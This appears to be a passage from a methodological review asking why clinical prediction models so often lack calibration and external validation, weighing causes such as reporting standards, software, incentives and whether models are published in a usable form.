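
The two trend reviews cannot show whether TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI have helped, because the papers they cover stop in 2021 and 2019, before either tool existed. Lusa and colleagues also suggest that a time lag could explain why models have not grown to use the larger datasets now available. A lag is a poor explanation for the lack of progress on calibration, which papers reported about as often in 2020–2021 as in 2005–2009.

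Saelmans and colleagues suggest that the standards may be too strict. PROBAST treats routine health records as a source of bias, and this was a main reason for the high ratings in their review. They point out that doctors will use the models on such records, so these may be the most realistic data for building and testing them. This is a fair criticism of one question in the tool, but it can't explain most of the high ratings elsewhere. In the machine learning review, 24% of the developed models were at high risk of bias for their participants and 84% for their analysis. In neurosurgery, 960 of the 962 studies at high risk overall had a high rating for analysis.

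Easy access to data and software probably explains much of the growth in the number of models. New models based on electronic health records rose from four in 2009 to 173 in 2019, as hospitals adopted these records. Software also lets a team fit many models at once, and the 152 papers in the machine learning review contained 1,429 models. But easy access to software is not the main cause of poor methods, since papers from 2005 to 2009 had the same gaps. Software may even have helped with internal validation, which a program can run automatically and which has improved more than calibration or external validation.

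Many teams may lack statistical help, but the evidence for this is thin. Saelmans and colleagues found that two hospital groups had produced a quarter of the models in use, and both had set up permanent teams of doctors, data scientists and specialists in hospital software. This suggests that expertise helps get models into practice, but not that it makes them better, because only one of those groups' models had an external validation. Missing guidance is not a full explanation either. Lusa and colleagues say that good advice has long existed for regression, though not for machine learning, yet most regression papers still leave out calibration.

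Few medical journals require authors to follow TRIPOD, so enforcement is weak. After 2015, the share of papers that measured calibration rose in the seven leading general medical journals but stayed near 30% in the broader samples. Strict editors and reviewers could explain the difference, but so could selection, because these journals can choose the best of many submissions without changing how researchers work.

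Incentives may also favour new models over tests of old ones. The bibliometric study suggests that funders' preference for novelty discourages such tests, and *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) argues that this work should get more credit. Publication patterns fit this explanation. From 1995 to 2020, researchers published about four papers that developed a model for every one that externally validated a model. Weak results are also rare. Only 8% of the 451 neurosurgery studies that gave an AUROC reported one below 0.70. Ghimire and colleagues consider this consistent with selective publication, though differences in task difficulty could contribute.

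A simpler reason for the shortage of validations is that nobody can test a model without having it. *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) lists insufficient reporting and the lack of user-friendly software among the barriers to using models in routine care. In Arshi and colleagues' follow-up, models presented in a usable form, such as a formula or a scoring chart, were validated at about four times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.2). Sample size and performance reporting made no clear difference to the validation rate.

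That result comes from only 18 papers with a later validation, and teams that publish their model may also do more to promote it. Still, it is the most direct evidence for any of these explanations. Missing intercepts are also easier for journals to fix than small samples, because an editor can refuse to publish a regression model without its intercept.
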